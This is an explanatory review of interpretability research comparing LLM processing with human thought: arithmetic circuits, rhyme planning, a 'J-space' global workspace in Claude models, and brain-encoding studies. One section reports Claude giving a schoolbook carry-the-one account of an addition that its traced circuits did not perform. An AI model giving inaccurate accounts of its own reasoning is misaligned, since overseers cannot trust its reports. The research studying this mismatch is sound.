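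The feature for 6 plus 9 works like an entry in a memorized addition table, and the model also used it in text that contains no written sum. In a citation of a paper in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. If the model had memorized the year of that volume, the replacement should not have had this effect.

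Interventions on the original sum also suggest that the paths are largely separate. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit was what 9 plus 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91, so the explanation is incomplete.

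### An algorithm or a bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that models have no single procedure for arithmetic. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on problems such as 226 − 68. To find which components mattered, they replaced each component's activations in turn with those from a different problem and measured how far the model's answer shifted.

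They then looked at individual neurons, the smallest units in a layer. In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough to produce most correct answers. About 91% of these neurons followed a recognizable rule. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the probability of numbers in that range. Others responded to properties such as an even first number. No single rule is enough to give the answer, but many of them together support 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", rather than a general algorithm or a store of memorized answers.

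Experiments that deleted neurons supported this account. Deleting all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. Deleting the neurons for all the rules that fit a problem did much more damage than deleting the same number of neurons for other rules. In Pythia, whose developers published copies saved during training, the heuristics were already the main source of correct answers in the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, and they hadn't replaced an earlier method.

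*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes research on the subject as split between those who find algorithms and those who find heuristics. Differences between models can't fully explain the split, because Nikankin's group and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. The split is partly about how to describe what neurons do. For example, a neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 5 can be described as following a rule and as reading a position on the circle with a period of ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled GPT-J's most important neurons as combinations of waves with their four periods plus a linear part, and the modelled neurons performed about 75% as well as the real ones. They accept that adding angles may be one method among several.

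The clearest link between the two accounts comes from Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model added 6 and 8 to get 14, then converted 14 to February, even though it represents the months in a circle of twelve and could have found the answer by moving round it. They showed this by copying activations between problems. When they copied activations from a month question into an unrelated sum, the model gave the predicted total more than 60% of the time (sometimes with a stray 100 added) and never gave a month. When they copied activations from 6 + 8 into a different month question, the model answered February about as often as it normally answers month questions correctly.

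The addition depended on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer. They formed groups that each computed the sum on a circle with a different period. The model used the same neurons for weekdays, hours and plain sums. In this case, the neurons are parts of one reusable adding mechanism, though they might seem to implement unrelated rules.

That resolves the conflict better for small sums than for arithmetic in general. Nikankin and colleagues found that, for each of the four operations, about 45% of the important neurons were specific to that operation. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix also explained addition better than multiplication and division, for which the bag of heuristics may still be the better description.

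### Why different models learn the same circles

The periods 2, 5 and 10 recur in different models, but this may be weaker evidence for the convergence view than it seems. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found these periods in how every model they examined represents the numbers from 0 to 999. The models included transformers, the design behind most LLMs, as well as newer alternatives and much older methods for representing words. But the same periods also appeared in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others. A periodic pattern in a model can therefore come from people's writing habits and play no part in the model's arithmetic.

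For a stricter test, Fu and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify a number's last digit from the model's representation of it. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a transformer with about 300 million parameters scored 85. An LSTM, an older kind of network, trained on the same text scored close to 0, even though it had a stronger pattern with a period of ten. The transformer's score depended on numbers appearing in meaningful contexts. It fell to 29 when the researchers swapped the numbers in each passage for those from another, and to about 0 when they replaced each number with a random one while keeping the overall frequencies the same.

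They also trained transformers on sums alone. Networks that learned to add numbers of up to nine digits developed usable representations with periods of 2, 5 and 10. These networks handle numbers in blocks of three digits, so they have to work out what remains after each full thousand. For example, 700 + 500 leaves 200 in one block and carries 1 to the next. Networks that learned only sums small enough to fit in one block didn't have to do this, and what they learned varied with the random starting point and the training algorithm. This may explain why Zhou and colleagues found no Fourier features in a network they trained from scratch on small sums.

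These results support the convergence view, because networks reached the same representation both from human prose and from arithmetic alone. A network therefore doesn't have to copy human thinking to develop it. But the periods come from the way people write numbers, not from the numbers themselves. When the researchers wrote the sums in base 15, the networks developed periods of 3, 5 and 15, and in base 16 they developed none that the probes could use. A network trained on ordinary numerals therefore picks up a human convention even if its training data contains no human reasoning. Not every network reaches this representation. The LSTM failed to, although adding shortcut connections between its layers largely fixed the problem.

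Fu and colleagues' probes for 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect in models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters, so large models have the circles too. The largest models may still add differently from the small ones, since Llama has a circle of months but doesn't use it to add months.

### Is the two-path method really unfamiliar?

Both of Claude's paths have human counterparts. Most adults know the sums of single digits by heart, and Lindsey and colleagues compare the last-digit path to this memorized knowledge. People also have a sense of approximate size that can work separately from exact calculation. In 1991, Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a patient with brain damage who could reject 2 + 2 = 9 but not 2 + 2 = 5. Someone who glances at a bill and expects a total of about 90 that ends in 5 is using the same two kinds of information as the model.

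A person using the schoolbook method gets the tens digit by carrying and may use an estimate to check the answer, whereas Claude's circuit uses the estimate to determine the tens digit. The two methods should therefore lead to different mistakes. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 + 59, ten too low, and can make this mistake only when the sum requires carrying. A model with a poor estimate could answer 85 or 105, and could also be wrong by ten on 31 + 54, which requires no carrying. Counting such errors in people and models would be a simple way to test whether the difference affects behaviour.

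The schoolbook method is also an imperfect standard, because people learn it for use on paper and may do something else in their heads. An adult might add 36 and 60 and then subtract 1. Lindsey and colleagues compared the model with standard human methods but ran no experiment with people. The month questions raise the same problem. Some people would count forward from August on their fingers, but others would turn August into 8, add 6 and subtract 12, which is close to what Llama does. Llama's errors were mostly on questions that run past the end of the year. When it named the wrong month, its internal sum was still correct in 63% of the tests, so its main difficulty was converting the sum back to a month, a step that people who count on their fingers don't need.

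Some of the difference probably comes from how the models read and write numbers. GPT-J, Pythia and Llama all read a two-digit number as a single token, so they have no separate columns to add, and they produce a two-digit answer all at once, whereas a pupil can finish the ones before starting on the tens. *Addition in Four Movements* cites studies that found components for passing on a carry in models with about 7 billion parameters. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer network on addition digit by digit and found that it processed the digits in parallel streams, with different algorithms for different positions. Nikankin and colleagues also warn that their conclusions may not apply to models that read one digit at a time. The two-path circuit is therefore evidence that one model adds differently from the schoolbook method, but weaker evidence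 that models in general add in a non-human way.

### The model's explanation of its own arithmetic

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The researchers traced the answer in the same conversation and found the two paths again, so Claude had described its own steps incorrectly.

They think the mismatch arose because the model learned the two skills differently. It learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it. It learned to add because training adjusted its parameters in whatever way improved its predictions, and nothing in training made its explanation match its calculation. On this account, the reflection view fits the explanation, which comes from people, better than the calculation.

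A false explanation isn't a sign that a model is unlike people, because people also give false reasons for what they do. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. Anthropic similarly notes in its summary of the Claude research that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work.

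The two cases aren't equivalent, though, because the shoppers missed one influence on a choice, while Claude's reply was wrong about a main step of the calculation. A person who has just added two numbers on paper can usually remember whether they carried a 1. A closer human comparison would be someone who does a fast mental sum and then describes it in schoolbook terms, but testing that description would require an independent record of what the person did, which researchers rarely have.

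### Recalling a fact and planning a rhyme

Other circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku look more like human thinking. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues swapped the Texas features for California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the features for Dallas, it named the capitals of other states, and when they suppressed those for naming a capital, it gave words that weren't capitals. The model also had a connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. It was therefore reasoning in two steps and using a learned association at the same time, as a person who knows Texas well may also do.

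The circuit for rhyme is more surprising, because pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it" and let it write the next one, which ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, so the model didn't wait until the end of the second line to look for a rhyme. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led naturally to "habit". In 25 other poems, they activated a word they chose at the line break, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some plans.

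Many people who write verse would recognize this approach, but the model didn't necessarily copy it from them. A finished poem doesn't show when the poet chose the rhymes. Some guides to writing verse do advise choosing the rhyme first, so the training data may have included the method. The task itself is also enough to explain the approach, because a line that has to make sense and end in a rhyme is easier to write if the last word is chosen first. The result therefore fits the convergence view at least as well as the reflection view. Testing a network trained only on finished poems, without any advice about writing them, would help to separate the two.

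The model also seems to keep some concepts separate from the language that expresses them. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, much the same features for smallness and for opposites were active each time, while other features selected the language of the answer. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language the prompt used. A bilingual person might describe translation similarly, as finding the idea first and then the word. English still had a special role, because the shared features had stronger direct links to English words.

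### What circuit studies leave out

These examples are simpler than most of what people use LLMs for, and researchers picked them partly because the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues say their technique gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The technique also treats as fixed which earlier tokens the network draws information from, so the traced circuit leaves out how they are selected, even when that selection is the important part of the computation.

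The selection could make models look more human than they are. Researchers interpret a feature by matching it to a human concept, such as Texas, rhyme or a number ending in 6, so a step that matches no human concept is likely to go unexplained. Finding humanlike steps is therefore weaker evidence of overall likeness than it seems, and finding clearly unfamiliar steps is more informative because the method is less likely to detect them.

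Researchers' expectations also shape the results. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the heuristic types themselves, based on patterns people can recognize. Kantamneni and Tegmark included the period of 100 partly because our number system is base ten. Interventions help test whether the model uses the patterns researchers find, but some require unnaturally strong changes. Feucht and colleagues had to multiply the strength of the circular components by ten to steer Llama's answers reliably, which they take as a sign that those components may not fully control the result.

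Models have also changed faster than the methods for studying them. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, and the 2026 study of month arithmetic used a model with 8 billion parameters. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. A reasoning model can write out the columns of an addition and carry the 1 in its text. If its answer depended on that text, the schoolbook method would be part of how it added, whatever circuits produced each written digit.

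## A shared workspace in the model and in the brain

Circuit studies trace one calculation at a time, so they reveal little about how a model's processing is organized overall. Human brains are organized so that people can describe and deliberately use only a small part of what their brains are doing. For example, a speaker can say what point she wants to make, but not how her brain chose the tense of each verb. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported a similar division in several Claude models, although nobody had designed it.

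### Global workspace theory

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, is one explanation of the division in people. It holds that the brain has many specialized processes, such as those for recognizing faces, parsing sentences and keeping balance, which run in parallel, mostly in isolation and outside awareness. A small part of what they produce enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all of them. A driver who notices that the fuel is low can then mention it, estimate how far the car will go, or change the route, because the processes for all three receive the same information. People can usually report what is in the workspace because the processes that produce speech receive it too.

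The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version of the theory that explains how neurons could do this. Neurons with long connections amplify one piece of information and spread it across the brain. These neurons are most common in the prefrontal cortex and other areas that combine information. In this version, entry to the workspace is all or none. About a quarter of a second after a visible image appears, activity suddenly spreads and sustains itself, which researchers call ignition. Activity from an image too faint to notice dies away. Activity from an image at the threshold either ignites or dies away, with little in between. The workspace also holds very little at once, so people concentrating on one thing can fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit.

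The theory has rivals, and not all neuroscientists accept it. It concerns access, meaning which information is available for reporting and reasoning. Anthropic's researchers tested only for access and took no position on whether a model has experiences.

### Reading the words a model could say

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), started from the idea that people can put the contents of the workspace into words. They looked for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, takes four steps:

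1. Run the model on a passage of text and record its activations at one layer.
2. For each token, calculate how a tiny change in the activation would change the final layer's activations, at that token and at every later one. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian matrix.
3. Average these matrices over all the positions in about 1,000 passages.
4. To read a new activation, multiply it by the averaged matrix. Then apply the step that the model itself uses to turn its final activation into a probability for every token, and sort the tokens from most to least probable.

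In symbols, *h*(*l*, *t*) is the activation at layer *l* and token *t*, and *W* is the matrix that the model uses to score tokens:

*J*(*l*) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*), over all passages and all positions with *t′* ≥ *t*

lens(*h*) = softmax( *W* × norm( *J*(*l*) × *h* ) )

Here "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words.

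The averaging matters because a concept has different effects in different passages. Suppose that strengthening the representation of a spider raises the score of "spider" by 0.2 in each of ten passages. It also raises the score of "8" by 0.9, but only in the one passage that asks about legs. From that passage alone, the representation would seem to mean "8". Averaged over all ten, the increase is 0.2 for "spider" and 0.09 for "8", so the lens outputs "spider".

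An older tool, the logit lens, skips the averaged matrix and applies the model's last step directly, which works less well in earlier layers. Another, the tuned lens, is trained to predict the model's output from its activations, and tends to show the final answer instead of the steps that lead to it.

The Jacobian lens links every token in the vocabulary to a pattern of activation at each layer. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so enough of these patterns added together could reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of only a few patterns, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of an activation is the sum of this kind that is closest to it. This part accounts for at most about 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

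They ran most of their tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lens gave mostly noise in the first third of the model's layers. From about 38% to 92% of the way through, it gave words for what the model was working on, many of which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, it gave the next token.

### Five tests of a workspace

Gurnee and colleagues first tested whether the model reports what is in the J-space. They asked it to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the lens's list just before the answer. When they swapped the strengths of the soccer and rugby patterns and changed nothing else, the model answered "Rugby".

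This result partly follows from the method, because the lens selects patterns by their effect on the model's output. For a more informative test, the researchers used concept representations they had found without the lens. They split each one into its J-space part and the remainder, then swapped each part separately. They did the same with two-step questions, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?", where the model has to identify the spider before it can answer.

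| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five when naming one | New answer ranked first on two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part was 6–7% of a concept's variation in the naming test and about 10–15% in the two-step test, but it produced most of the effect. The last row suggests that the rest worked mainly by changing the J-space at later layers. This is the best evidence that the J-space takes part in reasoning as well as in speech.

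Other tests of reasoning are consistent with it. Replacing the model's internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. Swapping the animal took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the model seems to use the animal before it has worked out the number. This is evidence against the possibility that the animal swap worked only because the spider pattern already contained some of the pattern for 8. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's list at successively later layers. The lens shows these results but not how the model computed each one, so they are compatible with the parallel paths for addition that Lindsey and colleagues found.

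To test whether the contents respond to instructions, the researchers asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens gave words such as "arithmetic" at earlier layers, then "nine" and then "seven" at later ones. The last layers held the rest of "crookedly", and the model's output contained no arithmetic.

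The evidence for deliberate control is weaker than this example suggests. In the broader tests, the target appeared in the J-space almost as often when the prompt only mentioned it as when the prompt told the model to focus on it. Telling the model not to think about the target made little difference to how often it appeared, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Describing the target as irrelevant made it appear less often, so instructions have some effect.

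The fourth test was whether one representation can serve many tasks, as the theory's idea of broadcast requires. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, gives an example in which replacing the representation of France with that of China changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. Across 16 kinds of question, such swaps produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps worked for countries, but none of 48 did for number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or that its representations of them don't match the patterns for number words.

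The last test was for selectivity, meaning that routine processing should not need the workspace. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French". When asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and it gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" for "hello". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and it still noticed an inserted French sentence. The results were similar across eight passages.

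A test with line lengths gave a similar result. Models keep track of how many characters a line contains so they can break it at the right place. While Sonnet 4.5 was only continuing a text, no count appeared in the J-space, and replacing the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model therefore has the information in both cases but brings it into the J-space only when it has to report it or use it in a new way.

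Gurnee and colleagues also deleted the ten most active J-space patterns at every token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the heaviest deletion, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero. The model's summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with nothing deleted. Its performance on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage was almost unaffected, and most of its predictions on ordinary text changed little. The deletion also reduced performance on mathematics problems less when the model wrote out its steps, probably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

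The split between the two groups of tasks doesn't quite match the split between deliberate and automatic thought in people. For example, the model got much worse at answering trivia questions, though a person who knows the answer often recalls it without effort. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a task could be defined as "automatic" for a model if it doesn't need the J-space. But that would make it true by definition that automatic tasks don't need the J-space. A fairer test would first find out which tasks people can do while their attention is elsewhere, and then check whether the model can still do those tasks after the deletion.

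### How close is the match to the brain?

Anthropic invited comments from Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the J-space a landmark finding and describe several similarities to the human workspace, as well as differences. They discussed drafts with Anthropic's team, which ran further analyses partly in response, so their commentary is an expert reading of the results, not an independent check.

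Gurnee and colleagues see one likeness in reportability, although they note that the J-space is constructed to contain what the model can report. Selectivity is better evidence because the method didn't guarantee it. They also see a likeness in broadcast, supported by evidence from the network's wiring as well as from the swaps. In the workspace layers, the next stage of processing amplified J-space patterns up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. A small group of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, was especially good at relaying J-space patterns. When the researchers put a concept into the J-space and asked the model what it detected, it named the concept 54% of the time. That rate fell to 9% when they disabled the relaying group, which made up 1% of the heads in the workspace layers, but disabling the same number of random heads did not lower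 it.

Dehaene and Naccache's first doubt was about ignition. They proposed presenting a stimulus at gradually increasing strengths to see whether J-space patterns switch on suddenly. Anthropic's team ran a related test, using mixtures of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the proportions changed. Even with the most ambiguous mixtures, the model settled on one country in most trials.

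This result shows an all-or-none choice between two strong interpretations, but ignition in people also determines whether a faint stimulus enters the workspace at all. Activity outside the J-space also became all-or-none, though slightly later and less sharply, so the switch may be a general property of the middle layers. Dehaene and Naccache suggested varying the contrast of an image shown to a model that accepts pictures, which would be closer to the human experiments.

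The model and the brain also differ in capacity. The J-space contains about 25 active patterns at a time, while most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. But many of the patterns overlap in meaning. After the model had read only the word "shark", the lens also gave "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the model read a list of 80 words from one category, nearly all of them appeared within the first few items, including words it hadn't read yet, so the patterns were probably representing the category. With unrelated words, only about six were present at once across all the workspace layers, and one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as evidence of a small number of coherent ideas.

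The team also tested whether two tasks interfere with each other in the model, as demanding tasks do in people. The model could keep citrus fruits and farm animals in mind together with almost no interference. But when one task was calculating 3² − 2, it rarely represented the answer and the other task's concept at the same token. The answer topped the lens's list in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the calculation was the only task. Dehaene and Naccache see signs of limited capacity in these results, but say it is unclear whether the limits are like those in people.

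The remaining differences are in how the two systems are built. Their theory predicts that the brain has specialized workspace neurons, while the J-space consists of patterns across the same units that do the model's other processing. They add that the brain may also use overlapping patterns, and that such details matter little to whether a machine can have a workspace.

Recurrence is a more important difference. Loops in the brain can keep a thought active and develop it for as long as needed, but an LLM passes information through its layers only once for each token. Successive layers can carry out some of the steps that a loop would, and the model can read back the tokens it has written. It has no activity between tokens, so it has no equivalent of the spontaneous activity of a resting brain. It also has direct access to its internal representations of every earlier token, whereas the contents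 of human working memory fade within seconds.

Claude also has no body that occupies a place and produces pleasure or pain. It has no lasting episodic memory either, because a conversation doesn't change its connections. Dehaene and Naccache therefore expect its representation of itself to be very different from a person's.

They also suggested giving Claude tests already used on people. In one, a person has to avoid an answer that comes readily to mind, which seems to require conscious access. In Anthropic's version, the model read a sentence about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then had to name a country the sentence was not describing. Deleting the pattern for France in the early workspace layers made the model about five times as likely to wrongly answer "France". The same deletion barely affected its ability to name France when asked which country the sentence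 described.

Another test involves linking two events separated by a delay. In Anthropic's version, the first word of a sequence determines the last, with unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, deleting the J-space harmed prediction of the last word across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. These tests are more useful than most for comparing models with people, because researchers can give both nearly the same task.

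### Other commentaries and an open model

Anthropic published two more commentaries in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, separate three claims. They consider the evidence strong for the weakest claim, that some of a model's representations are available for report and reasoning. They see signs, but not proof, of a stronger claim, that these representations form one connected system with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The strongest claim is that this system connects separate specialized modules, as the theory says the human workspace does. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found such modules, and Butlin and colleagues note that their existence in the brain is also disputed.

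Butlin and colleagues suggest another explanation for the evidence of broadcast. The lens selects patterns for their effects on later output, so the patterns it finds may have little else in common. The researchers add that the J-space is probably only an approximation of any real workspace, because the lens is limited to single tokens. It can show "blackmail" only as "black", for example, and can't show how concepts relate to each other. If the lens misses some of the contents, estimates of the workspace's capacity may be too low.

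The other commentary is by Neel Nanda, who leads research on the internal workings of language models at Google DeepMind. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he built a Jacobian lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B and replicated the core findings, so they are not specific to Claude. But on some of the Qwen prompts, swapping the intermediate concept had a similar effect to swapping the answer, which makes it harder to rule out that the two patterns overlap. Nanda is convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results, but he expects that some of the finer details won't hold in other models. He takes no firm position on whether this memory resembles a global workspace.

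Nanda also explains why such a memory should form. To calculate (3 + 4) × 2 without writing anything down, a model has to represent 7 somewhere, although 7 is in neither the question nor the answer. Many parts of the network may produce or use the same concept. After reading "Michael Jordan", for example, a model retrieves "basketball" and "Chicago" before it can tell which will be needed. If each concept has one consistent pattern, the parts of the network don't each have to learn a separate code for it. A result that only one component uses doesn't need a shared pattern, which would explain why the count of characters in a line normally stays out of the J-space.

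### Did the model learn its workspace from people?

Gurnee and colleagues, like Dehaene and Naccache, suggest that brains and models may have converged on a workspace because it is a good solution to a problem they share. Any system that has to chain steps together, reuse results and report on them could benefit from one. Nanda's argument supports this view because the argument depends on what the task requires and would apply equally if no person had written the text.

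Nobody designed the J-space, but that is weaker evidence than it seems that models work like brains. Engineers didn't decide that a small set of word-like patterns would have a special role, but they did build in a shared channel that every layer reads from and writes to, which makes broadcasting easy. Networks of this design might therefore develop something like a workspace even if they have little else in common with brains.

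Human text could also have contributed. Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space in a base model, so later training as an assistant didn't create it. But the base model had already learned from human writing. If the theory is right about people, that writing largely records what entered their workspaces, including what they noticed and the order in which they drew conclusions. A network might predict it better by separating what a writer could mention from everything else. The reflection view would then explain the likeness.

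Each view may explain part of it. The task alone can explain why intermediate results share a format, while the words and reactions that fill the J-space depend more on what the model learned from people. When the researchers told a trained assistant not to think about something, "damn" appeared in its J-space in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the base model. Both models had probably learned from text how people react to failure, and training as an assistant made the reaction much more common. The white bear effect resembles a human quirk, but it is not good evidence of copying, because mentioning any concept tends to bring it into the J-space.

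Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the J-space consists of words because an LLM acts only by producing words. They predict that models able to generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace. Finding one would show that a model's outputs shape its workspace, but not whether the model converged on a human-like workspace or copied it, because such models also learn from human pictures and captions.

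A more decisive experiment would train networks of the same design on computer-generated text in an invented language, with no human writing. The text could describe a simulated world of objects and include questions about it. One network would have to combine facts in new ways and reuse the same intermediate result for many kinds of question. Another would be trained on the same vocabulary but need only one-step answers. Researchers could then apply the Jacobian lens and repeat the swaps and deletions. If only the first network developed a workspace, the task would be the best explanation, as the convergence view predicts. If neither did, but a network of the same size trained on human text did, the reflection view would gain support. If both did, the workspace would probably come from the network's design.

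## Brain recordings and reading times compared with model activity

The workspace experiments compared models with a theory about the brain, but researchers can also compare models with recordings of brain activity. They give people and models the same text and check whether a model's activations predict what a scanner measures. Researchers can also use reading times. People slow down at words they don't expect, so researchers check whether those are the words to which a model gives low probabilities. Both kinds of evidence once suggested that models become more humanlike as they improve, but newer experiments have cast doubt on that.

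### How an encoding model works

Most of this research uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. An encoding model is a regression that predicts the activity in each voxel from an LLM's activations. Of the 25 fMRI studies that López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed, 22 used one. A typical study has five steps:

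1. People read or listen to a text while the scanner records every voxel about once every two seconds.
2. The LLM processes the same text, and the researchers save its activations for each word at one layer.
3. They shift the activations a few seconds later in time, because blood flow lags behind the activity of neurons.
4. Using most of the text, they fit a set of weights for each voxel that turns the activations into a prediction of that voxel's activity.
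5. They apply the same weights to text they had kept aside, and correlate the predictions with the recordings. This correlation is the brain score.

In symbols, *X* is a table of activations with one row for each moment, *w*(*v*) is the set of weights for voxel *v*, and *y*(*v*) is the recorded activity:

predicted activity *p*(*v*) = *X* × *w*(*v*)

brain score = correlation of *p*(*v*) with *y*(*v*) on the text kept aside

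Brain scans are noisy, so even a perfect model of the brain would predict them with a correlation below 1. Many researchers therefore divide a model's correlation by a ceiling, which they estimate from how well other people's scans predict one person's. If the ceiling is 0.4, a correlation of 0.3 becomes 0.75.

The method works for any task that both people and models can do, from hearing a story to learning a game. The regression, rather than the LLM, predicts brain activity, by giving weight to whichever of the LLM's thousands of activations help. A high score shows that the activations contain information that correlates with brain activity. It doesn't show what that information is, or that the brain and the model compute it in the same way.

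### What an untrained network can predict

In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared language models with brain recordings and reading times. Models that predicted the next word better also fitted the human data better. This suggested that the brain also works by predicting words, and that models were becoming more brain-like as they improved. Several later studies found that the fit kept improving as models got larger.

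In *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025) first repeated this result with 25 models and five datasets, two of fMRI scans and three of reading times. The fit rose significantly with model size on three datasets and showed no clear trend on the other two. But larger models also have more activations per word. The regression used 768 activations per word from the smallest models and 9,216 from the largest.

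More predictors can improve a fit even if the network that supplies them has learned nothing. Suppose readers slow down at the end of a sentence. In an untrained network with random parameters, each activation is an arbitrary mixture of the current word and the words before it. Some activations happen to be higher near the end of a sentence, and the regression can combine them into a rough signal for it. With 5,000 activations, the regression has a better chance of finding a good combination than with 500. The combination also works on new text because the network mixes new words in the same way, whereas pure noise would improve the fit only on the text used to calculate the regression weights. Engineers use this effect in reservoir computing, where they leave a large network random and train only a simple layer that reads from it.

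Lin and colleagues used the Pythia models, which are available both untrained and trained. The untrained models also predicted the human data better as they got larger, on four of the five datasets at every depth tested. The researchers subtracted each untrained model's score from that of its trained counterpart to isolate the contribution of training. That contribution shrank as the models grew, and the decline was statistically significant in 14 of 20 comparisons across datasets and layers. On both fMRI datasets and one of the reading datasets, it fell to zero at a few billion parameters.

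Lin and colleagues conclude that LLMs may be substantially out of line with human language processing, and increasingly so as they grow. Subtracting the untrained network's score from the trained network's doesn't quite support that. The two networks can get the same score by predicting different parts of the brain's activity, for example if one tracks the meaning of the text and the other tracks the position of each word in its sentence. The difference between their scores would then be zero, even though training had added something that the brain also responds to. The study does show that a rising brain score is not enough to conclude that larger models are more like brains.

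### What the match contains

Analysing residuals is a better way to separate these possibilities. Researchers first predict the brain recordings from simple properties, such as word length or sentence position, and subtract that prediction. Then they test whether the LLM's activations can predict what is left. López-Cardona and colleagues describe two such analyses that found linguistic content in the match. In one, specific linguistic properties of the text contributed to the match. In the other, Gabriele Merlin and Mariya Toneva found that part of the match in the brain's language regions remained after they accounted for individual words and for how well the models predicted the next word. So the match includes more than sentence position and vocabulary, even if simple properties explain much of it.

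The match also levels off long before the models stop improving. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (Oota, Rowtula and colleagues, 2026) used scans of nine people listening to stories. Models with 3 billion parameters predicted the scans about as well as models with 7 to 14 billion, while those with 1 to 1.5 billion did worse. The simpler explanation is that larger models had little room to improve, since a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model already scored 0.92 after division by the ceiling. It could also be that the extra abilities of larger models have no counterpart in the brain. The main comparison had no untrained networks, so it can't show how much of the score came from training.

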